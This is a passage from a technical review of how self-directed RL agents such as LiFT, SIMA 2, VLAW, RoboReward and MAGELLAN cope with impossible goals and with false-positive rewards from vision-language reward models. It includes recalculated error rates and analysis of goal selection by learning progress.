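| LiFT | Similarity to the proposed tasks | 50% |
| LiFT with human-written tasks | Similarity to the test tasks | 49% |
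| VPT | None after its initial training on human play | 19% |
| APT with MineCLIP | Variety of situations, as encoded by MineCLIP | 16% |
| APT | Variety of situations, as encoded by a simpler network | 14% |

The first two rows suggest that poor proposals do little harm, since human-written tasks brought no gain even though none were impossible. An agent that tries to shear a sheep with a sword at least practises walking up to sheep, which also helps with shearing and killing them. But both versions used the same flawed reward, so the comparison doesn't measure the harm from false-positive rewards. The published average could also hide worse results on the sheep tasks.

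The reward fixes mattered more. In shorter runs, the full method succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 33% without the smoothing and new-high rule. Replacing the plain similarity with a score relative to other tasks gave 35%. Agents that didn't start from VPT, a policy that already imitates human players, never succeeded. Nam and colleagues conclude that reward quality was the main obstacle to scaling up the method.

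LiFT's language model could therefore propose impossible tasks, and its sample list contains some. The agent could be rewarded on these tasks, since any clip that scores above 21 gets some reward. Nam and colleagues did not publish a false positive rate or the rewards for individual proposals. False positives could harm learning considerably, because *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found them more damaging than false negatives.

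### SIMA 2's task setter and judge

SIMA 2 plays three-dimensional games from screen images, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of Gemini that Google DeepMind trained further, mostly on human play. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), the company's announcement, states that it can go on to learn new games through self-directed play, with no more human data. The technical report, also called *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), describes the loop:

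1. A Gemini model, the task setter, gives the agent an instruction suited to the current state of the game.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model scores the video from 0 to 100 against a rubric. The rubric covers completion of the task and "directedness", which means avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle starts again.

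The SIMA Team prompts the task setter to propose tasks that are likely to be achievable from the current state, and reports no further check. In an earlier phase of training, in games the agent already knew, the team kept only tasks that a person could complete within a time limit.

In an unfamiliar game, it is hard to tell from the screen whether a task is possible. Suppose the setter tells the agent to open a barrel that is only scenery. The reward model has no access to the game's internal state, so it may also assume that the barrel can be opened. The setter and the reward model are both Gemini models, so the leniency that Lu and colleagues found within model families may apply, although their tests involved no video.

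The task setter can use the agent's scores to concentrate on weak skills, which helped the agent learn an unfamiliar crafting menu. This feedback could also make the waste worse, because an impossible task that the reward model correctly scores close to zero every time looks just like a weak skill. The report also mentions choosing tasks by likely learning progress, which should avoid this problem if the scores are accurate.

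### A scale set by comparisons

The SIMA Team checked the reward scores against human preferences between pairs of attempts. It adjusted the rubric until the scores agreed with these preferences on a small dataset. The team's report doesn't give the size of the dataset or the final rate of agreement.

Preferences are a weak check on false positives because they only rank two attempts and don't set a threshold for success. If one agent walks straight to the fake barrel and presses the right key while another wanders off, people would prefer the first attempt. Scores of 70 and 20 would match that preference, and so would 30 and 10, but the first pair includes a false success. The credit for directedness adds to the risk, since an agent can pursue an impossible task very directly. How much it adds depends on weights the team did not publish.

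The SIMA Team also collected yes-or-no human ratings of success, partly to calibrate reward models. Comparing these ratings with Gemini's verdicts would give a false positive rate, at least for achievable tasks. Neither the report nor the announcement gives this rate or the number of impossible tasks proposed. As with LiFT, nothing in the described method prevents an impossible task from being proposed or rewarded.

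### Gains in unfamiliar games

The main test was in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the SIMA Team had kept out of the agent's earlier training. The agent began with successful scores on fewer than a quarter of the tasks in a fixed list, which included gathering berries and putting out a campfire. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average passed that of experienced human players.

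The same kind of Gemini reward model guided the training and produced these scores, so they may partly reflect the judge's errors, like the scores from LMA3's own judge. The gains in Genie 3, a model that generates explorable worlds from text or images, have the same limitation. There the agent practised in city scenes, for example by looking for a lollipop in a candy store, and often gained 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural scenes it had not practised in. These were mainly navigation tasks, where seeing the target up close is nearly the same as success.

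A second experiment in ASKA is more convincing. This time the task setter chose what to practise, and afterwards people directed the agent through the game's technology tree, the sequence of tools and buildings that a player unlocks. The agent got much further than it had before the practice and built a shelter within an hour. Whether it built a shelter doesn't depend on Gemini's score, so any false rewards were not bad enough to prevent real learning. It is unknown how much practice went to tasks like the barrel.

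### Keeping only the tasks that seem to work

Newer systems filter the tasks. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a vision-language model picks out the tasks in a fixed library that are feasible in the current scene, and a robot chooses among them. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) lets a model propose tasks freely but keeps only those that the agent appears to complete within five attempts.

In *GameBoyWorlds*, the judge model first describes the video without seeing the task, then uses that description and the last eight frames to decide whether the agent succeeded. Because the first step leaves out the task, the description should be less likely to say that the agent is milking the cow when the agent is only standing there.

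The five attempts work against this protection. The agent stops at the first success verdict, so an impossible task needs only one false positive to get through. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of attempts, independently each time, the chance of that would be

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The filter would still remove about three quarters of the impossible tasks. The agent would practise the rest, which the judge had already got wrong.

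## Vision-language rewards tested with wrong instructions, and ways of making them stricter

Most of the checks on reward models described so far used tasks that an agent can complete. A more direct test for false positives is to take a recording of a successful attempt, change the instruction so that the recording no longer satisfies it, and see whether the score falls. In *Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a later version of *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) ran this test on reward models in three games.

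One of the games is Crafter. In Minigrid, an agent walks through a grid of rooms and must touch objects in a given order. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, the player climbs ladders and collects keys, and can go a long time without scoring.

The two reward models use cosine similarity, as LiFT does. Pixl2R compares the instruction with the latest frame only. ELLM-, a variant of ELLM with a fixed list of instructions, compares the instruction with a series of frames. Both build on CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. Huang and colleagues trained CLIP further on recordings of expert play paired with descriptions, using about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge and 80,000 for Minigrid and Crafter.

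### Six ways to alter a pair

The examples in this table are illustrations based on the instructions for Montezuma's Revenge.

| Alteration | Example | Does the recording satisfy the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Play the recording backwards | A climb down a ladder, reversed, with "climb down the ladder" | no |
| Negate the instruction | The same climb, with "do not climb down the ladder" | no |
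| Join two recordings and swap the order of one side | Key first and door second, with "open the door, then grab the key" | no |
| Join two instructions but show only one recording | The key only, with "grab the key, then open the door" | no |
| Join two recordings but give only one instruction | Key and door, with "grab the key" | yes, on most readings |
| Rephrase the instruction | "go down the ladder" | yes |

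The reward models distinguished matching instructions from unrelated ones, but they gave high scores to the altered pairs, especially those with negated instructions. Huang and colleagues plot these scores but don't give a false positive rate. A high score is correct for rephrased instructions, and arguably for a recording that contains more than the instruction asks for, so only the first four rows are evidence of errors.

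These errors have two likely causes. "Do not climb down the ladder" shares most of its words with the true description, which raises the similarity score, as it did in ELLM. Pixl2R also receives only a single frame, so it has no information about the order of events, and making the reward stricter would not fix this.

Huang and colleagues had also used similar altered pairs as negative examples in training, but the models still scored such pairs highly.

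Few of the altered instructions are impossible. For example, an agent can obey "do not climb down the ladder" by standing still. But the test measures a weakness that matters for impossible goals, many of which also differ from a familiar goal by one or two words. A reward model that overlooks "do not" may also overlook "lamp" in "grow red lamp".

### Good scores on ordinary pairs

Huang and colleagues report that precision in Crafter reached 98% on their regular test pairs, but agents trained with this reward still did badly. They conclude that a reward model can do well in validation and still produce many false positives when an agent meets unfamiliar situations.

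The conclusion is plausible, but the 98% is inconsistent with the other published scores. Combined with a recall of 97%, it would give an F1 of about 98%, but the published F1 is 85%. The accuracy, recall and F1 scores are consistent with each other. They imply that about 15% of the test pairs in every row below were true matches, which makes it possible to calculate the precision and the false positive rate.

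| Game and reward model | Recall | Published precision | Precision implied by the other scores | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, ELLM- | 97% | 98% | 76% | 6% |
| Crafter, Pixl2R | 98% | 98% | 62% | 11% |
| Minigrid, ELLM- | 98% | 73% | 66% | 9% |
| Minigrid, Pixl2R | 96% | 70% | 63% | 10% |
| Montezuma's Revenge, ELLM- | 95% | 88% | 83% | 3% |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Pixl2R | 98% | 83% | 63% | 10% |

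The two right-hand columns are recalculated, and Huang and colleagues may have averaged precision in a way that explains the gap. If the recalculation is right, the reward models already misjudged 3% to 11% of ordinary mismatches, which makes the agents' poor results less surprising.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a map of the false rewards during training showed that agents received them across large areas of the room and even for falling off cliffs.

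### False positives added on purpose

A learned reward model produces both false positives and false negatives, so it is hard to tell which kind of error harms training. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote simulated reward models for Montezuma's Revenge that read the player's true position from the game.

The accurate version rewards the player for reaching each target in the instructed order. A second version adds false positives by also giving a small reward anywhere within a certain distance of the target. A third version ignores the order, so the player can earn the reward for a later instruction without following the earlier ones.

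Some agents also received an exploration bonus, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The goal was to leave through a particular door. The learning score in the table is the area under the curve of total reward, which is higher when an agent learns sooner.

| Instruction reward | Exploration bonus | Learning score | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | all runs failed | 0% |
| Accurate | no | 0.287 | 100% |
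| None | yes | 0.550 | 100% |
| Accurate | yes | 0.608 | 100% |
| False positives near each target | yes | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Targets in any order | yes | 0.051 | 16.7% |

False positives near the targets led the agents into dead ends. An agent can learn to fall off a cliff close to a target because it passes through the rewarded area on the way down.

Agents rewarded for following instructions in any order did worst. They kept heading for the door named in the last instruction, although they had no key and could not leave through it. Many of these rewards were technically correct, because the agent had walked to the door. But the rewards kept the agent there, and the exploration bonus was not enough to draw it away.

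### Are missed rewards really cheaper?

Huang and colleagues conclude from this table that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They treat an agent without an instruction reward as one whose reward model misses every success. With the exploration bonus, that agent reached the goal every time and had a learning score of 0.550, while the agents with false positives scored far lower.

The answer is different in the first two rows of the table, where agents had no exploration bonus. Agents with an accurate instruction reward always reached the goal, and agents with no instruction reward never did. Missing every success amounts to giving no instruction reward, so it lowered the success rate from 100% to zero, and false positives could not have lowered it further.

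The conclusion therefore holds when something else already leads the agent to the goal, because the instruction reward then adds little and the agent loses little if the reward model misses every success. If the instruction reward is the agent's only guide, missed successes can be as damaging as false positives.

A second experiment varied the amount of error in two simulated models. One randomly left out some true rewards, and the other kept all of them but added small, one-off rewards at a given percentage of locations on the map. The missing rewards did less harm, but equal percentages don't mean equal numbers of errors. If a map had 1,000 locations and 20 targets, an error level of 10% would remove about two true rewards in the first model and add 100 false ones in the second.

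There is also good evidence that missed successes can seriously harm training. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's attempts from the agent's, and its output serves as the reward. As the agent improves, more of its attempts succeed, but the discriminator is still trained to treat all of them as negative examples.

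To measure the harm, Żołna and colleagues used the true outcomes to remove the agent's successful attempts from the discriminator's negative examples, and changed nothing else. On a task of walking to a named object, with a small set of demonstrations, success rose from 52.3% to 99.5%. These false negatives were errors in the training labels, while Huang and colleagues simulated errors in the verdicts. The effect on the agent is similar, because a discriminator trained on mislabelled successes can give low rewards to real ones.

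For an agent that invents its own goals, the trade-off between false positives and missed successes depends on whether the goal is achievable. A strict reward model cannot miss successes on an impossible goal, because there are none. On an achievable goal it can, and this may seriously impair learning in an agent like IMAGINE's, which has no exploration bonus and learns its invented goals from the classifier's outputs.

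### The theory behind the claim

Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to worry more about false positives. It replaces an earlier proof, which they marked as deprecated after a reviewer found it problematic.

The newer argument treats the instruction reward as a guess, h(s), about how much reward an agent can still earn from situation s. The true value, with the best possible policy, is V*(s). A missed success makes the guess too low, and a false positive makes it too high. Building on a theorem that Cheng and colleagues proved in 2021, Huang and colleagues look at the part of an agent's shortfall that comes from using such guesses. They call this part the bias, and it has an upper limit:

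bias ≤ (1 − β)γ · (B₁ + B₂)

B₁ = E*[ Σ (βγ)ᵗ⁻¹ (V*(sₜ) − h(sₜ)) ]

B₂ = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (h(sₜ) − Ṽ*(sₜ)) ]

γ is the discount on later rewards, and a lower β makes the agent rely more on the guesses. Ṽ* is the best achievable value when the reward includes the guesses. E* is an average over the situations the best policy would visit, and E is an average over those the agent's own policy visits.

B₁ adds up how far the guesses fall short along the best route. If no guess is too high, B₂ cannot be positive, so B₁ alone limits the bias. Guesses that are too low in parts of the game the best policy never enters don't add to B₁.

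A single guess that is too high removes this guarantee. B₂ then depends on where the agent goes, and the agent goes where the guesses are high. It may find more overestimates there, which raise B₂ further. This feedback is the core of the argument, and it is consistent with the behavior of the agents that kept walking to a locked door.

The formula gives only an upper limit on the bias, and a higher limit doesn't prove that an agent learns more slowly. The limit can also be high without any false positives. A reward model that never reports success has h(s) = 0 everywhere, so B₂ causes no trouble, but B₁ is as large as it can be without negative guesses. The agents with neither an instruction reward nor an exploration bonus were in this position, and all of them failed.

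If a goal is impossible and only achieving it earns reward, V*(s) is zero in every situation. Every positive guess is then too high, and only a negative guess can be too low. Applying the argument to impossible goals is an inference, since Huang and colleagues worked with tasks that an agent could complete.

### BiMI pays once and discounts frequent successes

Their remedy is a reward called BiMI (binary mutual information). For an instruction l and a recent trajectory τ, the reward is

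r = max(1[score(τ, l) ≥ q] − f(l), 0),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, q is a threshold, and f(l) measures how often the instruction has recently passed that threshold.

Huang and colleagues set the threshold q using recordings that truly match their instructions. With 100 such pairs, setting q at about the tenth-lowest score would let roughly 90 pass, which is the level they aim for. But their printed procedure sets q at the 90th percentile of the scores, which would let only about ten pass. The recall figures of 95% and above suggest that the threshold they actually used accepted most true matches.

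The agent receives the reward once when an attempt passes, then moves on to the next instruction. The original reward models kept rewarding partial similarity until the total reached a cap, so an agent could collect a lot of reward without completing any instruction.

The term f(l) is the average share of steps at which the instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" passes at 30% of all steps, whatever the agent is doing, a new success earns a reward of only 0.7, compared with 0.99 for an instruction that passes at 1% of steps.

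This would help with some of IMAGINE's impossible goals more than others. If a classifier accepted "go left right" whenever the hand was in the right half of the room, and the hand spent half its time there, the reward would drop by half. But if the classifier mistook a growing cat for a growing lamp in one step out of 200, the false reward would still be 0.995.

The next table shows how the agents did with Pixl2R. The score combines an agent's success rates on all the steps of a task, and DEIR is an exploration bonus.

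| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, paid once above the threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid, adding the original Pixl2R reward to DEIR lowered the score from 55.5 to 17.3, and BiMI reversed the drop. False positives were not the only cause, because the reward models also often failed to detect successes.

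Huang and colleagues report that BiMI improved on the original learned rewards by an average of 44.5% across the three games and both reward models, but the original rewards did worse than no instruction reward. BiMI combined with DEIR did much better than DEIR alone in Montezuma's Revenge, about as well in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter.

The instructions caused part of the problem in Crafter, because they describe a fixed route to a diamond and don't cover what to do when zombies attack. BiMI made the problem worse by reducing the reward for frequent successes, since a player has to drink water repeatedly to survive.

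### VLAW and a threshold of 0.8

A vision-language model that answers "yes" or "no" also assigns a probability to each answer, so a researcher can require a higher probability of "yes" before counting an attempt as a success. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that learns five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle.

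Real attempts are slow because someone has to reset the scene each time. In each round, the robot makes 50 real attempts per kind of task, and a world model generates videos of 500 more. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision-language model on real attempts with known outcomes, and it picks out the generated attempts that succeeded. The policy then trains on those and on the real successes.

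Guo and colleagues labelled 40 trajectories by hand and compared the labels with the reward model's direct answers.

| | Reward model: yes | Reward model: no |
|---|---|---|
| Person: success | 15 | 7 |
| Person: failure | 8 | 10 |

The reward model accepted eight of the 18 failures, a false positive rate of 44%. The sample is small, and the 95% Wilson interval is about 25% to 66%, but even the lower end is high. Only 15 of the 23 accepted attempts were real successes, so about a third of the examples chosen this way would have trained the robot on failed attempts.

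Guo and colleagues then accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8, and they report that this substantially reduced the number of false positives. Assuming the model and the question stayed the same, the stricter rule still missed at least seven of the 22 successes, because any attempt that passes it would also have received a direct "yes", and the seven successes missed earlier did not.

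Missed successes do little harm in VLAW because the policy doesn't train on rejected attempts. Each one wastes a single generated video, and the world model can make another. In IMAGINE, a missed success can enter training as a failure and push the policy away from behaviour that worked, so the same threshold would do more harm there.

The world model was a second source of false successes. Guo and colleagues replayed real actions in it and checked 50 clips in which the robot touched or moved something. When the world model had learned the tasks from expert demonstrations alone, it showed a success in 11 of the 20 clips where the real attempt had failed. After further training on the robot's own attempts, including failures, it did so in one of the 20. It also showed four of the 30 real successes as failures, up from two before that training.

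A stricter reward model would not have caught those 11 errors. If a generated video shows one block resting on another, success is the correct judgment of the video, even though the real robot would have dropped the block.

After two rounds, the robot's average success rate had risen from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% after training on real successes alone. The remaining false positives were evidently too rare to cancel the benefit of the generated attempts. Guo and colleagues varied the amount of data but did not train a policy on the direct yes-or-no answers, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the threshold.

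### Why a good threshold can fail on impossible goals

Both BiMI and VLAW use tasks that the agent can complete. For several reasons, a threshold that works on these tasks may not work as well on impossible ones.

BiMI sets its threshold so that about 90% of true matches pass. An impossible goal has no true matches, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to it. The rule also doesn't limit the share of false matches that pass. If an altered instruction scores as high as the original, any threshold that accepts the original will also accept the altered one.

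A threshold chosen to take failures into account, like VLAW's, works because failures at familiar tasks tend to score lower than successes. This may not hold for a new instruction, because a network's confidence doesn't automatically fall when its input is unfamiliar.

If the classifier gives the word "lamp" too little weight in the earlier example "grow red lamp", it might give a score of 0.95 when a red cat grows nearby (the numbers here are invented). Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would remove the doubtful verdicts but not this false positive. A threshold of 0.96 would remove it, but would also reject many real successes at growing cats.

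Training the agent makes false positives more common. Researchers usually set the reward threshold using attempts by an earlier policy, but the agent then learns to reach whichever situations score highest. If the goal is impossible, every situation that scores above the threshold is a false positive.

Even a large reduction in errors may not be enough over a long run. Earlier, a rough estimate for IMAGINE gave about 350 attempts at each invented goal. If a stricter threshold lowered the false positive rate on an impossible goal from 5% to 0.5%, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success in 350 attempts would still be

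1 − 0.995³⁵⁰ ≈ 83%.

The expected number of false successes would fall from about 17 to about two. The harm from those two would depend on how the agent uses them. They might have little effect on a policy that averages over many attempts, but LMA3 would store the action sequence and keep it until it found a shorter one.

A researcher could set a more suitable threshold by pairing recordings with instructions known to be impossible and raising the threshold until almost none of the pairs passed. As in the test suggested for IMAGINE, nobody would have to label the recordings. If none of 300 pairs passed, the false positive rate on such pairs would very likely be below 1%. The researcher would need to repeat the test during training with recordings of the agent's latest behaviour.

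### Negative examples from mismatched instructions

A threshold only changes how a reward model's scores are used, while different training data can change the scores themselves. Mismatched instructions are an easy source of such data.

Żołna and colleagues use the simplest method, which they call fake conditioning. They take a recorded attempt, replace its instruction with a random one from the list of known instructions, and label the result a failure. An attempt that reached the yellow key becomes a negative example for "go to the red ball". The label is very likely to be correct even if the original attempt succeeded, so the method also avoids the mislabelling problem described above.

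With the small set of demonstrations, this raised success at walking to a named object from 52.3% to 90.3%. Adding another network that learned to recognise unfinished attempts raised it to 98.9%. On the harder task of putting one object next to another, the two steps raised success from 26.9% to 91.4% and then to 98.2%.

Success depends on whose recordings are paired with wrong instructions. When Żołna and colleagues swapped instructions only on the expert's recordings, success on the harder task was 53.1% with the full set of demonstrations, compared with 99.1% when they swapped them on the agent's. The expert's recordings contain none of the agent's mistakes, and the agent seems to have exploited their absence.

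Żołna and colleagues worry that if the random instruction names an object that isn't in the room, the discriminator can reject the pair regardless of what the agent did. This shortcut would help an agent that invents goals, because a goal about an absent object is impossible in that scene. It would not help with the goal of growing the lamp, because the lamp is in the room but cannot grow.

Random swapping also cannot simply include invented goals, because the classifier would have many negative examples of "grow green tree" and no positive ones, and would learn to reject the tree goal as firmly as the lamp goal. IMAGINE's agent cannot count its partner's silence about invented goals as failure for the same reason.

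To separate the two, a person or model has to check the recording against a sentence that the partner never used. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of language and vision-language models for this. It starts from collections of robot videos that are almost all successes and produces failures in two ways.

The first way is to change the instruction. One model describes the video in detail, others write new instructions that the video satisfies only partly or not at all, and a final check removes video-instruction pairs with a wrong score. For a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove, the new instruction might be to put the pepper on the shelf, which counts as partial progress, or to clean the pot, which counts as no success. The second way is to keep the instruction and end the video before the robot finishes.

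A partner who only describes what happened will say that the pepper is in the pot, but never that nobody cleaned the pot. The chain of models supplies that missing sentence with the correct label, without the robot having to try and fail first. The chain is too slow to run while a robot is learning, so Lee and colleagues use it to train smaller reward models that give a score in one step.

The scores run from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. Lee and colleagues measure the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's score and the correct one, on 2,831 human-verified examples. Their larger model has an error of 0.665, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, the best general-purpose model tested, and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics.

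These errors can't be converted into false positive rates. An average error of about 0.67 could mean that two thirds of the scores are off by one point, which is fairly harmless, or that one in six is off by four points, so that complete failures count as perfect successes.

Lee and colleagues also trained their smaller model with parts of the data left out. RoboArena, in the last column, is a set of real attempts on one type of robot, scored by people. It includes natural failures, and every trained version had it in its training data.

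| Training data | Error, all robots | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen3-VL model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successes from other robots | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, with changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, with changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

In the second row, training on thousands of successes from other robots left the model worse overall than no training at all. The model had seen failures on only one type of robot, so it may have learned to give a 5 to videos of any other robot. IMAGINE's classifier, which has no negative examples for its invented sentences, could be making a similar mistake.

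Training with changed instructions repaired most of this damage, but beating the original model also required the shortened videos. The changed instructions may teach the model to attend to the instruction's exact wording, and the shortened videos may teach it to check that the robot finished.

On RoboArena, the extra examples made almost no difference. All the improvement came from the other robots, where the same methods produced both the training and test failures. Part of the gain could therefore come from training on the same style of failure.

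A trial on a real robot arm is better evidence. Lee and colleagues trained a policy with different sources of reward and tested it 20 times on each of two tasks that were new to the reward models.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

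Both tasks are achievable, and most of the instructions in the training data probably are too. The final check keeps an instruction only if it is coherent and grounded in the video, which should remove contradictions and goals about absent objects. An instruction such as "put the pot inside the pepper" might pass because both objects are in view, but Lee and colleagues don't count such cases or test them separately.

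Impossible instructions would be easy to add on purpose. A language model could write them about the objects in each video, and the correct score would always be 1. The data would also need achievable instructions with similar wording, including some that the video satisfies. Otherwise the reward model could learn to reject any instruction that sounds unusual, and an agent that invents goals would lose the unusual ones it could have achieved.

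## MAGELLAN: choosing goals when four in five are impossible

An agent wastes time on impossible goals even if its reward model rejects every attempt, so it has to stop choosing them. Choosing goals by learning progress, the change in success rate, should help because the success rate on an impossible goal stays at zero. *MAGELLAN*, a 2025 system for agents built on language models, tests this idea on a set of goals of which 80% are impossible.

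The environment in this experiment uses its own rules to decide whether the agent achieved a goal, so the reward has no false positives. The results therefore show how well learning progress filters goals when every reward is correct. We can only infer how it would work with a faulty reward model.

### Twenty million goals

Little-Zoo is a text version of Playground, with goals to grasp or grow an object. Plants still need water and furniture still never grows, but animals are harder to feed. A herbivore needs a plant that the agent has already grown, and a carnivore needs a herbivore it has already grown. To grow a lion, the agent might have to water a plant, feed the plant to a cow and then feed the cow to the lion.

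A goal in Little-Zoo is an instruction combined with a scene. "Grow lion" is possible only if the scene contains a lion, a cow, a plant and water. In IMAGINE, the partner always supplied the object named in the goal, so a goal could be impossible only because of the rules of the world. Little-Zoo has some goals like that too, such as growing furniture, but in most of its impossible goals the scene lacks an object the agent needs.

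There are 19,531,250 combinations of instruction and scene. This number equals 2 × 25 × 25⁴, which fits two verbs, 25 kinds of object and four objects per scene. If that reading is right, the chance that a random scene lacks the object named in the instruction is

(24/25)⁴ ≈ 85%.

Growing something also requires other objects, so almost all "grow" goals are impossible. Across both verbs, about 92% of goals are impossible. The paper's appendix gives the same figure, and the researchers explain there that they resampled the goals to lower the share to 80% for training. The main text gives 80% for the full set, which seems to be a mistake.

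### Predicting success instead of counting it

The researchers trained the agent for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 of these goals, an average of 20 attempts per goal. That is too few to measure progress on each goal separately. If an agent succeeded at a goal half the time throughout, the difference between its success rates in the first ten and last ten attempts would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so chance alone could easily look like learning.

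MAGELLAN instead trains a predictor that pools experience from all the goals:

1. A language model processes the instruction and the scene. A small network on top converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that the agent will succeed.
2. After each attempt, the environment returns 1 for success or 0 for failure, and training moves the predictions towards these outcomes.
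3. The program keeps an older copy of the predictor and runs both versions on the same goal.
4. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated learning progress.
5. The program samples goals in proportion to this estimate. It also picks some goals at random, at a rate that falls from 100% at the start of training to 20%.

In symbols, the estimate for goal g at time t is

|C_t(g) − C_(t−N)(g)|,

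where C_t is the current predictor and C_(t−N) is the copy from N steps earlier. If the predicted success rate for growing a certain plant has risen from 30% to 55%, the estimate is 0.25. It is close to zero for a goal that the agent has mastered and for one at which it always fails. The bars mean that the sign doesn't matter, so the agent also returns to goals that it is starting to forget.

The predictor can change its estimate for a goal the agent has never tried. Once the agent begins to succeed at growing cows, the predictor may also raise its estimate for goats, because the language model represents the two goals similarly. Failures at growing a chair can likewise lower its estimate for a table.

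Even after random choices fall to 20% of the total, about 16% of all attempts still go to impossible goals chosen at random, because 80% of the goals are impossible. This is true however good the predictor is. But without random choices, the agent could get stuck, a problem Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) describe in *HERAKLES*, a later system from the same group. A goal with a low predicted success rate would never get any practice, so neither the agent's skill nor the prediction could improve.

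### Ninety percent in every category

Across eight training runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined groups of goals to reach at least 90% success in every achievable category, from grasping objects to growing carnivores. The alternatives included one that tracked success separately for each goal and one that chose goals uniformly at random. Random selection also made learning unstable, perhaps because so many attempts could not earn a reward.

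Another baseline learned faster than MAGELLAN. It measured progress for whole groups of goals, and the researchers had put all the impossible goals into a single group. After a modest number of failures in that group, the program could stop choosing any of the group's roughly 20,000 goals. The baseline is useful as an upper comparison, but its grouping depends on information about which goals are impossible, which an agent that invents its own goals would not have.

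The researchers also tested how each method adapts to new goals. They interrupted one training run every 50,000 episodes, replaced all the goals, and continued from that point with each method. Romac (2026), a co-author, discusses two of these tests in *Grounding LLMs as Autotelic Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In one, the agent was learning to grow carnivores when the goals changed. MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new carnivore goals and did as well as the baseline with expert groups. In the other, the agent wasn't making progress on any goal when the goals changed. The expert groups then helped more, because the agent could find something new to learn without searching through the impossible goals one by one.

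### Impossible or just too hard

During training, the language model's internal representations of impossible goals separated from those of the other goals. The impossible goals also clustered by the reason they failed, such as which object was missing. The predictor learned a good deal about how Little-Zoo works from successes and failures alone, without labels for impossible goals or explanations of why they were impossible.

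The predictor wrongly grouped a few goals about growing carnivores with the impossible ones, which Romac attributes to the agent not having fully mastered them. Goals that the agent had only recently learned tended to lie near the boundary between possible and impossible goals.

This kind of mistake is hard to avoid, because the predictor estimates what the agent can do now, not what is possible in the environment. An impossible goal and one the agent hasn't yet learned both have a success rate of zero. If the predictor puts a lion goal in the wrong group, the agent will practise it only when it comes up at random or when progress on similar goals raises the estimate. With 25,000 goals and 20% of choices made at random, each goal comes up at random about once in 125,000 episodes, so the agent depends heavily on learning from similar goals.

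A filter based on learning progress can therefore exclude achievable goals, even with exact rewards. With a learned reward model, it could also favour impossible ones.

### If the verdicts were wrong

If the agent in Little-Zoo had to judge success with a reward model like IMAGINE's, the predictor would learn how often the reward model signals success. For an impossible goal, this is the false positive rate, so any change in it would count as learning progress.

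The table shows four invented goals at five points in training. The reward model for the second goal has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| Goal and reward | Measured success at five points | Progress between points |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable, exact reward | 0%, 20%, 55%, 85%, 95% | 20, 35, 30, 10 |
| Achievable, learned reward | 10%, 26%, 54%, 78%, 86% | 16, 28, 24, 8 |
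| Impossible, constant error | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Impossible, error that the policy exploits | 5%, 25%, 60%, 85%, 90% | 20, 35, 25, 5 |

A constant error doesn't count as progress, so the program would give the goal no priority. This is an advantage over a method that favours goals with some successes and some failures, because a goal with a 10% success rate would look hard but achievable.

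In the last row, the rising rate leads the program to practice the goal more, which gives the policy more chances to exploit the error. The rate rises by 85 points in total, compared with 76 for the achievable goal with a learned reward. The program would therefore practice the impossible goal slightly more than a real goal that the agent was mastering.

Such a rise can happen with an ordinary policy. If a scene has a cow but no goat, and the reward model accepts a grown cow for "grow goat", the agent's measured success with goats will rise as it gets better at growing cows. The predictor could then extend this apparent progress to other scenes without goats, because MAGELLAN pools experience across similar goals, which is also what made it efficient.

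Even a constant error rate might cause trouble when most goals are impossible. With exact rewards, every attempt at an impossible goal returns zero. With a false positive rate of 10%, occasional successes would make the predictions fluctuate, and the absolute value in the formula turns both upward and downward fluctuations into progress. If the estimates for 20,000 impossible goals each moved by one percentage point, while 500 achievable goals each improved by 30 points, the totals would be

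20,000 × 0.01 = 200 and 500 × 0.30 = 150.

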